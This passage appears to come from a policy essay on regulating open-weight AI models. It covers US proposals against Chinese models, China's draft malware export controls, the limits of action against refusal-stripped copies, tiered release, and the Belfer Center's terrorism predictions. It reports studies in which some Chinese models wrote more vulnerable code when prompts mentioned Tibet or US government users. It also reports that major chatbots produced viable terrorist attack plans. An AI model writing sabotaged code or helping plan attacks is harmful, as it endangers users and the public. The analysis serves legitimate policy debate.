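A power to block releases would be the first of these measures that could keep the weights of a dangerous American model off other people's computers. It would do much less about Chinese models, because the US government could punish Moonshot or forbid American sites to host its weights, but Moonshot could still publish them from Beijing.

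On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a report on Chinese models with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees also propose a national programme to produce American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading closed models for training.

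American companies use these models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Uren notes that this count misses companies running models on their own machines. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

Uren finds the committees vague about the security risks. The committees warn that ordinary tests might miss problems, but this is true of any AI system, and the companies they questioned seemed to know it. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

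The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a CrowdStrike study in which DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Until somebody can explain these results, they are a reasonable ground for keeping such models out of sensitive government work. They don't establish sabotage, because training can have unplanned side effects, and the institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

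That rule covers what the government buys. It protects an agency from a model that might harm its user, but has no effect on a criminal who wants a model without refusals.

### China's draft controls

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules mostly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and contain less on testing for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 China added draft export controls on AI tools for malware.

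An export control normally requires a seller to get permission before sending a listed item abroad. This suits a hacking product with a known foreign customer better than it suits open weights, which a developer releases to every country at once by publishing them. The effect of the controls will depend largely on how the final rules define a tool for malware. If the definition covers any model that can write an exploit, it could stop Z.AI and Moonshot from publishing their best models. If it covers only products made for attacks, the controls will not apply to those models or to copies that other people have modified to remove their refusals. Under either definition, the controls would not apply to weights that are already abroad.

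Even the narrow version could matter if it led Chinese officials to test models before release. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China is possible on biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. The same may be true of self-spreading malware, which could easily spread back to its country of origin.

### What the rules can do about an altered copy

Suppose that someone has removed the refusals from a capable open-weight model, and 5,000 people in several countries have saved the result.

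Release rules cannot affect these copies, but they determine how capable the next generation will be. Limiting that capability still has some value in cybersecurity, where an old model becomes less useful as people repair the flaws it can exploit, but much less in biology, where a correct answer about a pathogen stays correct.

Requiring hosting sites to remove the altered model would stop casual users from finding it, but would not delete the copies on the 5,000 machines. Even if police wiped 99% of those machines, 50 copies would remain, and the owner of any one could upload it again. The requirement works better in the first days after a release, before many people have downloaded the file. Sites would also have many models to check. Stephen Casper said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a search of Hugging Face with the right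 keywords now finds 15,000 uncensored models, about twice what he reported a year earlier.

*Guardrails Under Test* proposes extending duties to inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers. This seems more promising than trying to track down copies of model files. A company such as Abliteration.ai has an address and a bank account, and it offers a model stripped of its safeguards to people who couldn't run one themselves. A regulator could require it to verify its customers' identities and look for patterns of abuse. Some customers would move to a private machine or a foreign provider, but either takes more effort or skill.

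The effect of limits on rented computing power depends on the size of the model. Such limits make no difference to someone running gpt-oss-20b on a good home computer. A criminal who wants to run the larger K3 will probably have to rent, and a cloud company that checks identities could make renting riskier for the criminal, even if it can't see what the machine is doing. Current American policy instead targets Chinese AI developers. An interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November is meant to stop them from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and would not affect a fraudster who rents a single server.

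Criminal law applies whatever the model's size. Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are crimes with or without AI, so prosecutors don't need a new offence for most of what the 5,000 might do. But they do need to find the offender, who may be out of reach in a country friendly to them, as CopyCop's operators are in Moscow. A law against possessing the model would let police act sooner. The British government announced one in 2025 for AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Such a law works for a tool with a single criminal purpose, but extending it to every abliterated model would also criminalise security researchers and novelists who use one.

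Stronger defences reduce the damage from every copy of a model, even copies nobody has found. A company that has patched its software and split its network into isolated sections is harder to attack with any model. But patching software doesn't protect a woman whose photograph someone feeds to an undressing tool, and defences against a new biological virus take years to develop.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks that restricting access in general may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It wants rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls. The example supports most of that, but rules on hosts and inference providers can still deter the many other people who would give up if a stripped model took more than a few minutes to find.

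### Tiered release and safe harbours

No rule works well on copies that already exist, so the decision to release matters most. Özcan and colleagues object that one company can now release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. In July 2025 they proposed tiered release under shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers would publish a model openly only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Where a credible threat of misuse remained, they would restrict access or withhold the weights.

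The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, worries instead that American companies publish too little. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. The institute would grant this protection on the condition that any company using it releases capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once these have passed independent risk evaluations.

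Both proposals call for an independent evaluation before release. Tiered release requires a developer to justify publishing a model, whereas a developer in the safe harbour has promised to publish and can hold a model back only if it fails the evaluation. That could put pressure on evaluators when a release date is near. A government could make tiered release compulsory for every developer in its territory, but the safe harbour would bind only companies that wanted its antitrust protection, which would not include Chinese developers.

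The safe harbour has a further difficulty. Its releases have to be good enough to win users from Chinese models and safe enough to publish, which requires

*C* < *A* ≤ *S*

where *A* is the ability of the American model, *C* is that of the best Chinese open-weight model and *S* is the highest level that evaluators consider safe. The institute thinks such a range exists but may be narrow, and it also has to avoid releases that threaten companies' intellectual property. If *C* keeps rising and *S* stays fixed, the range eventually disappears. American companies would then have to stop competing in open weights, or evaluators would have to raise the limit because the danger was already available. That second course is the ratchet that worried OpenAI's researchers. American models could still win on price or trustworthiness at equal ability, so the range might last a little longer than the formula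 suggests.

Tiered release has a similar problem when only some countries adopt it. It would still stop a developer from being the first to publish a dangerous ability, and the first release carries the largest marginal risk.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. The predictions are meant to be testable, whereas arguments about open weights often rest on forecasts too vague to test. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

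He expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction would be hard to prove wrong, because people would probably call any closed model that helped with a massacre poorly safeguarded. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. If all four count as poorly safeguarded, the prediction rules out very little. The forecasters could make the prediction testable by listing in advance which closed services they consider well protected. An attack planned with one of those services would then count against the prediction.

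The focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks may also miss the kind of attack that happens first. The same article draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using major AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. A piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. An AI-assisted bombing that killed 60 people would pass Casper's threshold for deaths but would not count as a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It would strongly suggest that developers and governments had been watching for too few kinds of attack.

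Casper said an open-weight system might match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking "by around Christmas", because open models stay about six months behind closed ones. On Z.AI's own ExploitBench figures from August, GLM-5.3 was still nearly 24 points behind Mythos 5. A fair comparison would have one independent team run both models with their safeguards off, on long attacks as well as short tasks, because open models have done worse on the long ones.

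He also thinks there are credible risks of a major attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Two years without one would not refute that, because a credible risk may not materialise. If an attack does happen, investigators may need the attacker's computer to find out whether an open-weight model was involved.
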